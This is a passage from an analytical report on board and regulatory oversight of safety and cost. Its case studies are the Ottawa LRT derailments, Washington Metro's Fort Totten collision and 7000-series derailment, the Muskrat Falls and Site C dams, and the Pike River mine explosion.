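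All parties agreed that the second derailment happened because Alstom's workers had not tightened the bolts properly when they put the wheel assembly back together. They had taken it apart during repairs after the first derailment. Hourigan blamed poor quality control, including a lack of proper checklists and records for work that one shift began and another finished. The 2019 trial could not have revealed this mistake, because workers made it two years later.

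The cause of the first derailment was still in dispute when the inquiry reported. In a preliminary analysis from May 2022, Alstom blamed heavy sideways loads on the axles, particularly in sharp curves, which it attributed to the alignment of the track, the fit between wheel and rail, and the way the trains were driven. RTG disputed this but had not produced an analysis of its own. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which alone had the legal power to determine the cause, was still investigating.

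Engineers had, however, identified a mismatch between the wheels and rails before the line opened. Two safety documents recommended a working group to monitor the wear, but management failed to act and the group was never set up. That failure might have mattered more to the first derailment than the pass mark did, since trial running measured how far the trains travelled, and a train can complete its planned distance while its bearings are wearing out.

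After the derailments the city hired an outside safety firm, Transportation Resource Associates, which approved the plan for returning the trains to service. The project had already had an independent certifier and an independent safety auditor. Hourigan recommended that outside safety advisers report directly to the council or its transit commission, because senior staff had shown they could not be relied on to pass information along. When he wrote in November 2022, the city and RTG were cooperating better and service was more reliable, but the measures to address the problems behind the first derailment were still temporary. RTG's 30-year maintenance term runs well beyond 2026, and the council will need its own source of safety information for the whole term.

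### How Washington's signals lost a train

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority, usually called Metro, runs the railway in the American capital and its suburbs. On 22 June 2009 one of its trains hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 others to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the signalling system had failed to detect the stationary train.

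The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how this happened. Metro's track is divided into electrical sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal is strong enough when it arrives, it lifts a relay, which indicates that the section is empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles carry the signal from one rail to the other, so too little of it reaches the receiver and the relay drops. A broken connection would also make the relay drop, which would delay trains but keep them apart.

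The dangerous failure is a false signal that holds the relay up. At Fort Totten, the transmitter's electronics produced stray pulses that leaked through the equipment rack into the receiver. The pulses resembled the proper signal, so the relay stayed up even with a train on the track.

The control system sends speed commands only to sections where it detects a train, so an undetected train receives none and begins to stop. For five days, almost every train that entered the faulty section went undetected there, coasted through and was detected again in the next section. On 22 June, however, a train that had slowed for traffic ahead stopped entirely inside the faulty section, which was 738 feet long. The system continued to send the train behind it commands to travel at 55 miles an hour until the two collided.

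### Warnings before Fort Totten

Four years earlier, another track circuit had failed to detect trains in the tunnel near Rosslyn station. Two operators each saw a stationary train ahead and braked in time, stopping by their own estimates about 50 feet and 20 feet short. Metro's engineers replaced every component of the circuit but never established why it had failed. They also developed software to search for undetected trains and a more thorough test for technicians to use.

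Technicians usually tested a circuit by laying a metal connection across the rails near one end of a section, to imitate an axle, and checking that the relay dropped. The improved test repeated this in the middle and at the other end. After the collision, the NTSB found that the Fort Totten circuit detected the connection at the transmitter end but not in the middle. The improved test would have exposed the fault, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew of the procedure.

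On 17 June 2009, five days before the collision, a crew replaced a component of the circuit, and the circuit then kept switching between "occupied" and "empty" with no train present. The crew leader said she had tested it at three points and watched it detect two trains, but Metro's data showed that it had missed the first. She reported the switching to the maintenance centre, which opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. A supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains," and most of the nine other repairs that technicians completed over the next five days were for faults that prevented controllers from routing trains.

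The circuit's alarms were easy to miss in the control centre. Metro had classed alarms of this type as minor, so the software displayed each one briefly and then deleted it.

Metro's backlog of safety work was also a warning, and a much simpler one to understand than an unreliable track circuit, which few boards would expect to hear about. Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia jointly monitored Metro's safety through the Tri-State Oversight Committee, which reviewed Metro every three years and listed the corrections Metro needed to make. In February 2010, 48 of these corrections were still open, including some from 2004 and two that concerned the Rosslyn near-collisions.

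The committee could not make Metro complete them. Only one of its six members worked for it full time, and before the collision it met once a quarter. Its members needed Metro's permission to enter the railway's property. The Federal Transit Administration, the national agency for public transport, lacked the authority to regulate Metro's safety directly.

### Why the NTSB blamed Metro's board

Metro's board had six directors at the time. Local government bodies in Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia appointed two each, so all six were politically appointed members as this report uses the term. At the NTSB's public hearing, the board's chairman said its job was to set broad policy and goals and to respond if Metro was not meeting them. He said the general manager did not routinely brief directors on open safety corrections. The board relied on management to identify the issues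 that needed its attention, he said, and "we don't second guess them on that".

This is close to the usual view of a supervisory board's role. But Metro's safety plan required the general manager to give the board regular information on audit findings, unfinished corrections and federal recommendations. Management failed to provide it, and the board did not insist on getting it. A safety presentation dated 25 June 2009, three days after the collision, covered injuries on escalators and in car parks, derailments, fires and doors that opened at the wrong place, but none of the information that the plan required. As at BP, the directors saw many safety figures but few indicators of major hazards.

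The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the faulty circuit equipment and Metro's failure to put the improved test into general use. It listed the board's ineffective safety oversight as one of six contributing factors. The others included Metro's lack of a safety culture, the manufacturer's failure to provide an adequate maintenance plan, and the weakness of the Tri-State committee. The newspaper AFRO reported that Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB member, spoke of failures "up to and including the WMATA board of directors". The NTSB reissued its report in April 2026 and announced no changes to these findings.

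Directors could have asked how many safety corrections were overdue, and why, without understanding stray pulses. But asking might not have prevented the collision. The two corrections from the Rosslyn incident might have led directors to ask whether technicians were using the improved test, but management could have answered, in good faith, that it had issued the instructions. Someone independent would have had to ask the technicians to find out whether they were following them.

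Metro's safety department was not equipped to do this. A federal audit after the collision found that a quarter of its posts were vacant. The department had been reorganised six times since 2005, and Metro had employed four chief safety officers since 2007. At the time of the collision the chief safety officer reported to the chief administrative officer, although the Tri-State committee had asked in October 2008 that the safety officer report directly to the general manager.

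### A committee for safety and a commission with power

Metro gave its chief safety officer that direct line in July 2009. It also began letting the Tri-State committee onto its property, and the committee started meeting at least monthly. Metro's board had dealt with safety in a committee that also handled customer service and operations, but it later set up a safety committee.

These changes did not solve the problem. In January 2015 an electrical fault filled a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station with smoke, killing one passenger and injuring 91 people. Engineering studies from the 1980s had already found that the tunnel fans were too weak, but Metro had not fixed them. The NTSB concluded that Metro had taken steps to improve safety since Fort Totten, but that its safety management still had serious weaknesses.

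The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) replaced the Tri-State committee and began work in 2019. It approves Metro's safety plan, requires corrections, and can order trains out of service, which is a form of stop authority similar to that of the building authority in Berlin. The commission does not answer to Metro's management or board.

### The wheels that moved

On the afternoon of 12 October 2021, a 7000-series train, Metro's newest model, derailed three times. The first two times, near Arlington Cemetery and Largo Town Center, the wheels returned to the rails by themselves and the train kept running. The third time, in a tunnel near Rosslyn, the wheels stayed off the rails. The train was carrying 187 passengers. Nobody was seriously injured, but the evacuation did not begin until about an hour and a half after the final derailment (WMSC, 2024).

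Each wheelset on these trains is an axle with two wheels pressed onto it. The axle is a few thousandths of an inch thicker than the holes in the wheels, and the tight fit holds the wheels in place. According to NTSB's *Derailment of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train Near Rosslyn Station* (2023), two wheels on one axle had gradually moved outwards until they were about two inches too far apart. Ordinary rails can tilt slightly under the extra pressure, but the track at a switch is more rigid, and it forced a wheel up and off the rail.

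Metro had seen this fault before the new trains entered service. In 2014 it found wheels out of position on more than 30 of its older cars, and a consultant's report the following year recommended a tighter fit. Metro adopted the tighter fit for the 7000 series in June 2017, three months after it found the first case in that fleet. By then the manufacturer had assembled many wheelsets to the old specification, and 493 of the 748 new cars entered service with them, including the one that derailed.

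The Office of the Chief Mechanical Officer, which was responsible for railcar engineering, relied on inspections every 90 days to catch further cases. They found four faulty wheelsets in 2017, one in 2018, four each in 2019 and 2020, and 18 in 2021 before the derailment, more than in the previous four years combined. The fleet had grown over this period, but deliveries ended in 2020, so growth can hardly explain the jump.

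Nobody in the department was tracking the trend. The manager of the 7000-series programme told investigators that he had not known about the increase. He considered the problem very important but had kept it off an internal list of urgent issues because cases were rare and he expected inspections to catch them. That judgement was defensible when inspectors were finding four faulty wheelsets a year among about 3,000, but it became less so in 2021. The wheelset that derailed had passed its last inspection 75 days earlier, and the NTSB could not determine how much of the movement occurred after that inspection.

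The NTSB concluded from interviews with Metro's officials that nobody at Metro outside this department knew about the moving wheels on the 7000 series until after the derailment on 12 October 2021. The department had not told senior management, so the board cannot have learned of the defect from management before then. Kawasaki, the trains' manufacturer, knew of individual cases because it replaced the faulty wheelsets under warranty and met the department's staff every week.

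Newsday reported that Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, blamed a poor safety culture and said Metro had communicated the information badly internally. WTOP's *NTSB criticizes ‘ineffective safety culture’ at Metro leading up to 2021 derailment* (2024) quotes her as calling the derailment "100% preventable". A statement printed by Trains, apparently from Kawasaki, blamed Metro's previous leadership, saying that Metro had supplied the wheelset design and then failed to tell Kawasaki when it tightened the fit on its older cars.

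In 2009 Metro's board had failed to ask for listed information that the safety plan entitled it to see. In 2021 the figures were in one department's inspection records, but nobody had added them up. The NTSB did not name the board in its probable cause finding. A director with railway experience might have asked which recurring defects the engineers were watching, but the engineers had not noticed the increase.

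### What the commission could and could not do

On 17 October 2021, five days after the derailment, the WMSC ordered Metro to take all 7000-series trains, more than half of its fleet, out of service, which severely cut the timetable. The old Tri-State committee had no power to give Metro such an order. A second WMSC order in December set conditions for the trains' return, including better internal oversight and the commission's approval of Metro's plan. Metro kept the trains out of service until June 2022, according to Fox 5 DC's *NTSB releases final report on 2021 Metro derailment of 7000-series car*.

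But the commission had not found the defect either. It had approved the safety plan that took effect in December 2020, which let each department decide whether to analyse trends in its data. It issued an audit of Metro's railcar programmes on 14 September 2021, four weeks before the derailment, but ordered the trains out of service only after one had derailed. NTSB's *Passenger Railcar Wheelset Alert* warned other railways that a widened wheelset is hard to spot in a routine visual check. To find the defect, the commission would have needed a year-by-year comparison of Metro's measurements.

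Metro has since required departments to analyse trends in more circumstances and report them to an executive safety committee. In its report on the derailment, the NTSB asked Metro to expand this work and the WMSC to monitor it. Metro also inspected every wheelset in the fleet and found about 50 more that had reached or exceeded the limit. On 31 July 2023 it began replacing all the wheelsets with more tightly fitted ones, a job scheduled to take three years. It planned to inspect the remaining old wheelsets every 30 days until then.

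## Muskrat Falls and Site C: two Canadian dams under government-appointed boards

Nobody at Washington's transit authority had added up the inspection records that showed the wheels were moving, but managers at Muskrat Falls, a hydroelectric dam in Labrador, did add up their figures. *Muskrat Falls*, the report of a public inquiry led by Richard LeBlanc (2020), found that their internal forecasts in 2013 showed the project hundreds of millions of dollars over budget. The chief executive did not pass these forecasts to the provincial government. The board did not learn how far contractors' bids had exceeded the estimate until it was too late to turn back.

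Partway through construction of Site C, a dam on the Peace River in British Columbia, the builders found that the foundations of the powerhouse and spillways needed strengthening. Each province owned its dam through a Crown corporation, a state-owned company with government-appointed directors. Site C had far more specialist oversight than Muskrat Falls. Yet its budget grew by a slightly larger percentage, according to figures in BC Hydro's *Lessons Learned Report to Inform Future Major Capital Projects* (2025).

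| | Muskrat Falls | Site C |
|---|---|---|
| Crown corporation | Nalcor Energy | BC Hydro |
| Government approval | December 2012 | December 2014 |
| Approved cost, with financing | C$7.4 billion | C$8.775 billion |
| Later estimate | C$12.7 billion (March 2020) | C$16 billion (February 2021) |
| Increase | 72 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Main stability question | Quick clay in a natural ridge | Weak rock layers under the right bank |

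The Muskrat Falls figures cover the dam, the power station and long transmission lines. The Narwhal (2021), a Canadian news site, put the total at C$13.1 billion in July 2021. BC Hydro attributed C$1.6 billion of the increase in Site C's budget to the pandemic. Without that sum, the budget would have grown by about 64 per cent.

### Nalcor's directors and managers

LeBlanc described Nalcor's directors as sincere and dedicated, but none had specialised knowledge or experience of building very large projects. They could not effectively challenge management about cost, schedule or risk. The provincial government knew this and still relied on them for oversight. Guy Holburn, who studies energy regulation and governance, testified that the board had been far short of its full membership during a critical period, as Roberts (2019) reported in *Expert says 'I feel sorry for the board' as Nalcor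 governance scrutinized*.

LeBlanc was surprised that the directors had not hired a consultant who knew large hydroelectric projects. A board can hire one even when it has no say over who joins it. He did not say in his key findings whether the directors had asked the government to appoint members with construction experience.

The managers also lacked experience with dams. Edmund Martin, the chief executive, had spent 25 years in the oil industry, mainly on financial and commercial matters. Gilbert Bennett, the vice-president in charge of the project, had never worked on a hydroelectric scheme or any project of this size. The core project team came from oil and gas, and only one of its members had worked on hydroelectric or transmission projects.

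Nalcor recognised the problem and in February 2011 hired SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, to manage engineering, purchasing and construction. SNC-Lavalin started badly. LeBlanc found that Nalcor's project team had never fully intended to give the firm its whole role and used the weak start to take over most of it. By March 2013, when Nalcor formally announced the change, SNC-Lavalin led only the engineering.

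Even directors who knew nothing about dams could have asked who would now supply the experience that Nalcor's staff lacked. LeBlanc found that neither the executives nor the board had properly assessed the risk of the change.

### The cost warnings of 2013

The approved construction cost of C$6.2 billion included C$368 million for ordinary overruns, which proved inadequate. Nalcor had expected to pay C$752 million for the largest contract, which covered the powerhouse and spillway, but two of the four shortlisted bids were C$400 million higher and the other two were C$1.2 billion higher. According to LeBlanc, management must have known by April 2013 that the whole reserve was gone. By the end of November, the successful bids exceeded the estimates by about C$600 million, or 25 per cent.

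SNC-Lavalin's project director, Normand Béchard, was also worried that an overrun would damage the firm's reputation, so he commissioned a risk assessment. A panel of SNC-Lavalin employees found a "very high risk" of a C$2.4 billion overrun, or 39 per cent of the budget, according to The Independent's *Major questions on SNC-Lavalin report remain unanswered*.

Accounts of what happened to the assessment partly conflict. SNC-Lavalin's former chief executive, Bob Card, said he had discussed its contents with Martin in April 2013. Martin denied an accusation that he had known about the assessment and kept it from the government. LeBlanc found no definitive evidence that Nalcor had received a copy in 2013. But company emails showed that members of the project team knew the assessment existed and chose not to ask for it, most likely because they feared it would become public. The public learned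 of it in 2017.

SNC-Lavalin worked for Nalcor's management, not its board, so the firm's warning had to pass through the managers whose estimate it contradicted. If the contract had entitled the firm to report major risks to the directors, the project team could not have kept the assessment from them by declining a copy.

The last good chance to reconsider came in November 2013, before Nalcor completed its federally guaranteed borrowing. Cancelling after that could have been financially devastating for the province. LeBlanc found that before the board met on 14 November, Martin told the chief financial officer to remove slides showing a C$300 million increase, which would have brought the cost to C$6.5 billion. VOCM, a Newfoundland broadcaster, reported that Nalcor's internal projections had by then reached C$7 billion.

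Martin (2020), in *Statement of Edmund Martin*, disputed the finding that directors had not known about the increase. He quoted testimony from the board's chair, Ken Marshall, that before the financing closed "we had discussed the 6.5". VOCM reported that Marshall also told the inquiry that nothing nefarious had been going on. In one of his key findings, LeBlanc wrote only that it was "unlikely" that Nalcor had told the board. But even if Martin is right about the C$6.5 billion, management's own forecasts that year ranged from C$6.8 billion to C$7 billion.

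The engineering firm MWH Canada had been checking the project for the federal government and the lenders. In two drafts that November, it called Nalcor's 6.7 per cent reserve "aggressive" and wrote that reserves for similar projects in remote places were typically two to four times as large. The 29 November version omitted this passage. Nalcor had hired MWH, as was normal practice, but Nalcor was also heavily involved in editing the firm's reports. The lenders had little reason to object, since the province had promised to pay whatever it cost to finish the dam. Provincial ministers were reassured by MWH's work but did not ask for these drafts.

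A director who had built dams would probably have challenged the size of the reserve without seeing any draft. This is the clearest example at Nalcor of what specialist knowledge could have added. But non-specialists could also have questioned the reserve. LeBlanc pointed out that even cursory research would have shown that overruns above 50 per cent are not unusual for such projects.

### What the oversight committee could examine

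The province set up an oversight committee in March 2014, about four months after the financing closed. Its members were all civil servants, who reported to the cabinet and lacked the expertise to supervise such a project. They hired the consultancy Ernst & Young to provide that expertise, but the firm was not allowed to fully review cost, schedule and risk until 2016.

Nalcor resisted the committee and withheld some information as commercially sensitive, which LeBlanc considered unjustified. Before 2015, the committee's reports only repeated what Nalcor had told it. In June 2014, Nalcor announced a construction budget of C$6.99 billion when it already knew of C$7.5 billion in costs.

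A new provincial government ordered the full review in January 2016. Ernst & Young delivered its report in April, the same month Martin left and the whole board resigned. The next chief executive, Stan Marshall, had a strong background in hydroelectric and transmission projects. LeBlanc found that the committee then began to receive reasonable cooperation. The estimated construction cost reached C$9.1 billion in June 2016 and C$10.1 billion a year later.

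LeBlanc recommended an independent process for appointing directors, guided by a regularly updated list of the skills the board needed, and reasonable pay for them. He also urged the province never to plan, approve or build a project costing C$50 million or more without an independent expert review.

### The North Spur

A natural ridge called the North Spur holds back part of the reservoir at Muskrat Falls. It contains quick clay, which forms when fine particles settle in the sea and fresh water later washes out the salt between them. Quick clay can bear a load while undisturbed, but it can turn to liquid once disturbed. If one part gives way, the clay next to it has to carry more weight and may also fail. Filling the reservoir raises the water pressure inside the ridge.

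A collapse could flood communities downstream. Vardy and Penney (2017), two critics of the project, warned of possible deaths in Happy Valley and Goose Bay. To their knowledge, nobody had used quick clay as part of a dam, and they asked for an independent panel to review the design.

SNC-Lavalin designed the works that stabilised the ridge, and several specialists examined the design or the ridge itself, including Serge Leroueil, an authority on sensitive soils. Occupy Newfoundland (2014), a local blog, tried to obtain Leroueil's review under the province's access to information law. Its author had also attended lectures by the engineer Stig Bernander, the project's best-known technical critic. The blog complained that Bernander relied entirely on public documents, apparently without asking Nalcor for more, and that Nalcor did not respond to him by releasing its own documents.

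MWH Canada also looked at the ridge. According to Uncle Gnarley (2016), a blog highly critical of the project, the firm reported that Nalcor had failed to record important notes about the quick clay.

LeBlanc examined the reports and concluded in 2020 that Nalcor and the province had considered the ridge's safety appropriately. He found the stabilisation work adequate and reasonable by industry standards.

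Bernander and Elfgren (2021) still maintained, in *Stability of the North Spur at Muskrat Falls*, that rising water pressure could push part of the ridge into the deep river below the falls. They proposed compacting the soil with piles, or grouting and draining it, and again called for an expert panel. Their publication includes a discussion that denies the danger. *Construction and protest at Muskrat Falls*, a chapter in a University of London Press book, cites experts who consider the ridge unsafe.

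On balance, the evidence favours LeBlanc's conclusion. The Independent Engineer (2022), who continued to monitor the project, reported no dam safety concerns and no unusual conditions since the reservoir filled. A few years without problems do not rule out a rare landslide, but the instruments would probably show some kinds of trouble, such as rising water pressure or movement, before a collapse.

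### Why Nalcor did better on the ridge than on cost

Nalcor clearly handled the stability of the ridge better than it handled the budget. The board is harder to credit for this. LeBlanc praised Nalcor and the government for their attention to the ridge but did not single out the directors, who had as little experience with quick clay as with construction contracts.

The division of work is a better explanation. SNC-Lavalin kept the lead in engineering after losing most of its other duties, so people who knew dams designed the stabilisation. Nalcor's oil and gas managers controlled the cost estimate and had a motive to keep it low, because a higher estimate might have stopped the project. The ridge also attracted outside specialists and persistent public critics, while the bids and forecasts that revealed the overrun were confidential.

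Nalcor handled the danger of methylmercury much worse. Bacteria can produce this poison when a reservoir floods soil and plants, and it builds up in fish and in the people who eat them. Nalcor maintained that the effects would not reach Lake Melville, downstream of the dam, where Inuit communities depend on wild food. In 2011 an environmental review panel rejected this claim and asked for a full assessment. The Nunatsiavut Government, which represents Inuit in Labrador, paid for its own study after the province refused to fund one. The study, published in 2015, predicted methylmercury levels 25 to 200 per cent higher than Nalcor had estimated, and effects farther into the lake.

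After protesters shut down the site in 2016, the province agreed to set up an independent expert committee. In September 2017 and April 2018, the committee recommended ways to limit the contamination. The province approved one of them, which was to cover wetlands, in January 2019, too late to do the work before the reservoir began to fill in July. When LeBlanc reported in March 2020, Nalcor and the province had carried out none of the promised measures. People had discovered and reported the danger well in advance, but those responsible, mainly the provincial government, failed to act.

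### Weak rock under Site C

BC Hydro already had dams on the Peace River, and it had several advisers on Site C. According to BC Hydro, the Technical Advisory Board, an international panel of engineers, had been involved since the feasibility stage. In 2018 a Project Assurance Board replaced an earlier project board. Its job was to see that BC Hydro finished the dam safely, on schedule and within budget. Ernst & Young, the independent oversight adviser from 2017, reported to both the assurance board and the provincial government.

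Critics doubted that the assurance board was independent. The Narwhal reported that the board included six BC Hydro directors and a consultant whom construction unions had once commissioned to write a report favourable to the dam. The board did not publish its findings. The provincial utilities regulator received quarterly reports on the project but had no power to ask questions about them.

Site C stands on an ancient seabed, with weak layers of clay, silt and shale in the rock. The powerhouse and spillways are on the right bank. A reservoir pushes such structures downstream, and friction in the rock beneath helps hold them in place. But water that seeps into the rock pushes upwards and carries some of their weight, which reduces the friction and makes it easier for them to slide along a weak layer.

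BC Hydro had studied the rock before construction. During the work, it installed instruments, mapped the ground as crews exposed it and adapted the design to what it found. The right bank problem emerged at this stage. The company had foreseen the risk of geotechnical trouble, which it considered unlikely but potentially very expensive.

Provincial officials knew of the danger more than a year before the public heard about the worsening ground problems and rising costs. Documents released under freedom of information law described the dam's stability as a "significant risk" in May 2019, according to an investigation by The Narwhal summarised in The Daily Climate's *financial mismanagement*.

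BC Hydro's own list of lessons gives some support to the view that warnings moved too slowly. It calls for clear, timely reports that give supervisors early notice of unlikely but very damaging events, and for supervising bodies to understand fully what such events would do to the budget and schedule. A board could not learn this from a traffic-light rating or a single probability. A non-specialist would find it much easier to use a statement such as "There is a small chance that the foundation will need an extra billion dollars of work."

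### The reviews of 2020 and 2021

BC Hydro's *Site C Geotechnical Safety Overview Report* says that in autumn 2020 the company settled on a two-part repair, which the Technical Advisory Board then assessed. The assurance board commissioned a further review to check whether the repair was technically sound and met Canadian dam safety guidelines. In Berlin, by contrast, the airport's board had accepted management's assurance that an interim plan for smoke extraction would work.

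The provincial government had meanwhile asked Peter Milburn, a former deputy finance minister, to review the project. He examined governance, the ground problems, risk, and the management of construction and contractors' claims. His report was dated 10 October 2020, during a provincial election campaign, and the government later released only a summary. The Narwhal asked whether the government already knew the cost was rising when it called the election early, but the question remained unanswered.

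Milburn's 17 recommendations included giving the assurance board more independence, more expertise and a stronger mandate, and improving BC Hydro's risk reporting. According to Watershed Sentinel's *Site C*, a critical account of the summary, Milburn blamed very difficult engineering challenges rather than incompetence, but noted that people had known for decades that the site was unstable.

In February 2021 the Government of British Columbia (2021) accepted all the recommendations and announced the new C$16 billion budget. It also published a review by two independent dam experts, John France and Kaare Hoeg, who confirmed that the repair would work and that the project would meet the highest safety standards. The government kept both men on to oversee BC Hydro's construction of the new foundations.

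In-Sights' *Damn the torpedoes, full speed ahead* (2021), a post on a blog opposed to the project, complained that the experts brought in for the quick review had already worked for BC Hydro. Past work for a client can make an expert less willing to criticise it, but few people know this kind of engineering, and many of them will have worked for large dam owners. The critics had a stronger case about secrecy, because although outsiders could read France and Hoeg's reasoning on the foundation, they could not compare Milburn's full report with the government's summary.

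In May 2021 the government restructured the assurance board under an independent chair, Mitchell Gropper. According to the Government of British Columbia, its appointees included Amanda Farrell, who ran the province's major transport projects, and a specialist in dams and heavy construction. The specialist also sat on the Technical Advisory Board, so he could explain that panel's advice to the other members but was less well placed to question it independently. By June, BC Hydro (2021) reported that most of Milburn's recommendations were in place.

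### The repair and the finished dam

Workers installed 96 large concrete-filled pipe piles to carry the foundation deeper into the bedrock. BC Hydro also redesigned the channel that brings water to the powerhouse and spillways, with better waterproofing and drainage to reduce the buildup of pressure in the rock. The right bank work added C$1.141 billion to the budget. Other large increases in 2021 came from the pandemic, the main construction contract and additional staff.

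BC Hydro admitted that neither the contingency nor the separate project reserve was large enough to cover the full cost, the regional news site EverythingGP reported. The company called the pandemic unforeseen but acknowledged that it had understood the potential ground problems.

The reservoir reached its normal level in November 2024, and the last of six generators entered service on 8 August 2025. In October 2025 BC Hydro reported that the right bank foundations, the channel and the dam had performed as designed or better. Instruments showed movements and water pressures within the expected ranges. The company had spent C$14.5 billion by the end of June and still expected to finish within the C$16 billion budget.

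BC Hydro wrote this account for its regulator after only about a year of operation, so it is early evidence from an interested party. But it is based on measurements that outside experts can check. The company planned to continue monthly inspections of the reservoir's banks into 2026, partly to decide when the public could safely use the boat launches.

### Comparing the two dams

The two dams give little support to the idea that expert oversight keeps a project on budget. Site C had an international engineering panel and an independent adviser, and its budget still rose by more than 80 per cent. Specialists appear to have helped more with the engineering. At both sites they worked out how to make unstable ground safer. Some came from the same company, SNC-Lavalin (now AtkinsRéalis), which stabilised the North Spur at Muskrat Falls and was part of Site C's design team.

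The most useful difference between the two dams is who controlled the outside reviews. Nalcor's managers narrowed consultants' instructions and influenced the wording of their reports. Site C's assurance board ordered its own check of the foundation repair, which was closer to independent assurance, although most of that board's members may still have been BC Hydro directors.

Several other differences could explain the results. Site C's builder had long experience with dams, whereas Nalcor's managers had almost none. The rock under Site C and the clay at Muskrat Falls posed different engineering problems. British Columbia could also learn from Newfoundland's mistakes, since LeBlanc published his report seven months before Milburn finished his. It is unclear how much LeBlanc's report influenced Milburn or the government.

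Both governments also received important information after making their largest commitments. In 2017 British Columbia's utilities regulator compared continuing, suspending and cancelling Site C, and the government decided that December to continue. It learned how serious the right bank problem was only later, when stopping would have wasted much more money. The dam specialist joined the assurance board later still, after BC Hydro had chosen the repair, so we cannot tell from Site C whether such a member would have noticed the problem sooner.

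## Pike River coal mine: a board that relied on management's assurances

Like Site C's assurance board, the board of Pike River Coal was late to recruit specialists. It was still looking for directors who knew underground coal mining when the company's mine on the West Coast of New Zealand's South Island exploded on 19 November 2010. Twenty-nine men died in the blast or from the poisonous air that followed it. Two others, some distance away in the access tunnel, escaped.

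The government appointed a judge, a consultant and Queensland's commissioner for mine safety to investigate. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012) concluded that a large volume of methane had ignited, and gave several possible sources for the gas and the ignition. It also concluded that the directors had not made sure anyone was managing safety properly, and that mining should have stopped until the company could control the risks.

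Much of what the commission wrote about the board rests on the testimony of its chairman, John Dow. Gordon Ward, who was chief executive until seven weeks before the explosion, had moved to Australia and refused to give evidence.

### Gas, air and a single tunnel

Coal contains methane, which escapes as miners cut into the seam. Air containing between 5 and 15 per cent methane can explode. Mines stay below this range by draining gas from the seam in advance, diluting the rest with fresh air and constantly measuring what remains. If 50 cubic metres of air leave a working area every second, including half a cubic metre of methane, the methane makes up 1 per cent of the air. If the flow falls to 10 cubic metres a second while the coal releases as much gas as before, the share rises to 5 per cent.

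Fans move air through a mine, and barriers called stoppings direct it to where people are working. If the stoppings leak, a fan can run at full power while the air near the miners barely moves. Pike River's main fan was underground, and its back-up was on the surface. The explosion damaged the back-up, and nobody could restore the ventilation quickly because the main fan was inside the mine.

The only tunnel into the mine was 2.3 kilometres long. The alternative in an emergency was the ventilation shaft, whose lower section had collapsed. The glossary of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012) describes the bypass around that section as 2.5 metres across, with a 55-metre vertical ladder. The shaft also carried used air out of the mine, so men escaping a fire might have had to climb through smoke. The commission concluded that the mine had no suitable second exit.

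In September 2010 the company began hydro mining, which uses high-pressure water to cut coal and is known to release large quantities of methane. It was also digging new roadways and drilling ahead into the seam. Its ventilation and gas drainage could not cope with all this work at once.

### What the miners reported and what the board heard

Supervisors called deputies inspected the mine on each shift and wrote reports. In the 48 days before the explosion, deputies and workers reported explosive levels of methane 21 times and lower but potentially dangerous levels another 27 times. They were still reporting excess methane on the morning of the explosion. A worker later admitted that he had briefly taped a plastic bag over a methane monitor that morning.

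The company's own instruments were in poor condition. Only one sensor in the passages that carried used air out of the mine still sent readings to the surface. According to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, this sensor hung from a rope at the top of the ventilation shaft and was wet and muddy on 4 November.

Management had much of this information but did little with it. Nicholas Davidson, the lawyer for the victims' families, said people at the mine had reported more than 1,000 incidents and the company had completed only five investigation reports. His remarks appear in *Pike River Lessons for directors and senior leaders* (2013), which the Forum, a New Zealand business group, published after two seminars.

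The directors met every month and received an operations report with a section on health and safety. Its statistics were mainly injury rates and working time lost through accidents, measures that had also misled BP's managers before Texas City. According to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, the board appears to have received nothing showing that the ventilation or gas monitoring worked. It also had no analysis of near misses. Dow testified that he had not known that methane frequently exceeded 5 per cent or that workers were bypassing safety devices (Barrett, *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures*).

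The directors knew that methane was dangerous in general. On 15 November, four days before the explosion, they questioned the mine's general manager, Douglas White, about its safety systems at the first board meeting he had attended. He told them that managing methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem, according to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*. The commission thought this meeting was the closest the board had come to challenging management on such matters.

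Someone who had managed a gassy coal mine would probably have wanted to know what methane percentages "nuisance" referred to. A director without that experience could still have asked how often methane had reached the explosive range since hydro mining began, and the deputies' reports contained the answer.

### The directors' backgrounds

The commission listed six directors at the time of the explosion, none of whom held a management post.

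| Director | Background |
|---|---|
| John Dow, chairman | Career in metal mining |
| Raymond Meyer | Professor and mechanical engineer |
| Antony Radford | Chairman of New Zealand Oil & Gas, the largest shareholder |
| Stuart Nattrass | Joined as an independent director; the commission gave no profession |
| Dipak Agarwalla | Nominee of an Indian shareholder that made coke from coal |
| Arun Jagatramka | Nominee of another Indian coke producer |

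Dow had held executive posts with Newmont Mining in Indonesia, the United States and Latin America, and run its Australian business for three years, according to Tomlinson's *Pike River Coal appoints independent directors*. He was an experienced mining executive, but a career in metal mining may give little practice in controlling methane, which comes from the coal.

Davidson told the seminars that none of the directors had worked in or managed an underground mine. The commission's wording is narrower. Its chapter *Organisational structure* states that none of them appeared to have underground coal mining experience, and the next chapter refers only to the "local" underground coal industry. Neither chapter rules out that Dow had worked in or managed underground metal mines.

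Peter Whittall, who succeeded Ward as chief executive at the start of October 2010, had 30 years' experience in coal mining, mostly in Australia, according to NZ Herald's *New CEO for Pike River*. The commission did not list him as a director, but the law firm Sprintlaw describes him as one. If he joined the board when he took over from Ward, it had a member who knew coal mining for the seven weeks before the explosion. But he had been general manager since 2005, so he would have been judging his own work on safety.

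### A committee that stopped meeting

The board had delegated safety supervision to a health, safety and environment committee made up of Dow and Meyer. The committee was supposed to assess how well management identified and controlled risks, review serious incidents and check that the company obeyed the law. In September 2010 the company told the New Zealand stock exchange that the committee's members had mining and engineering experience, and that Pike River had "a strong safety culture".

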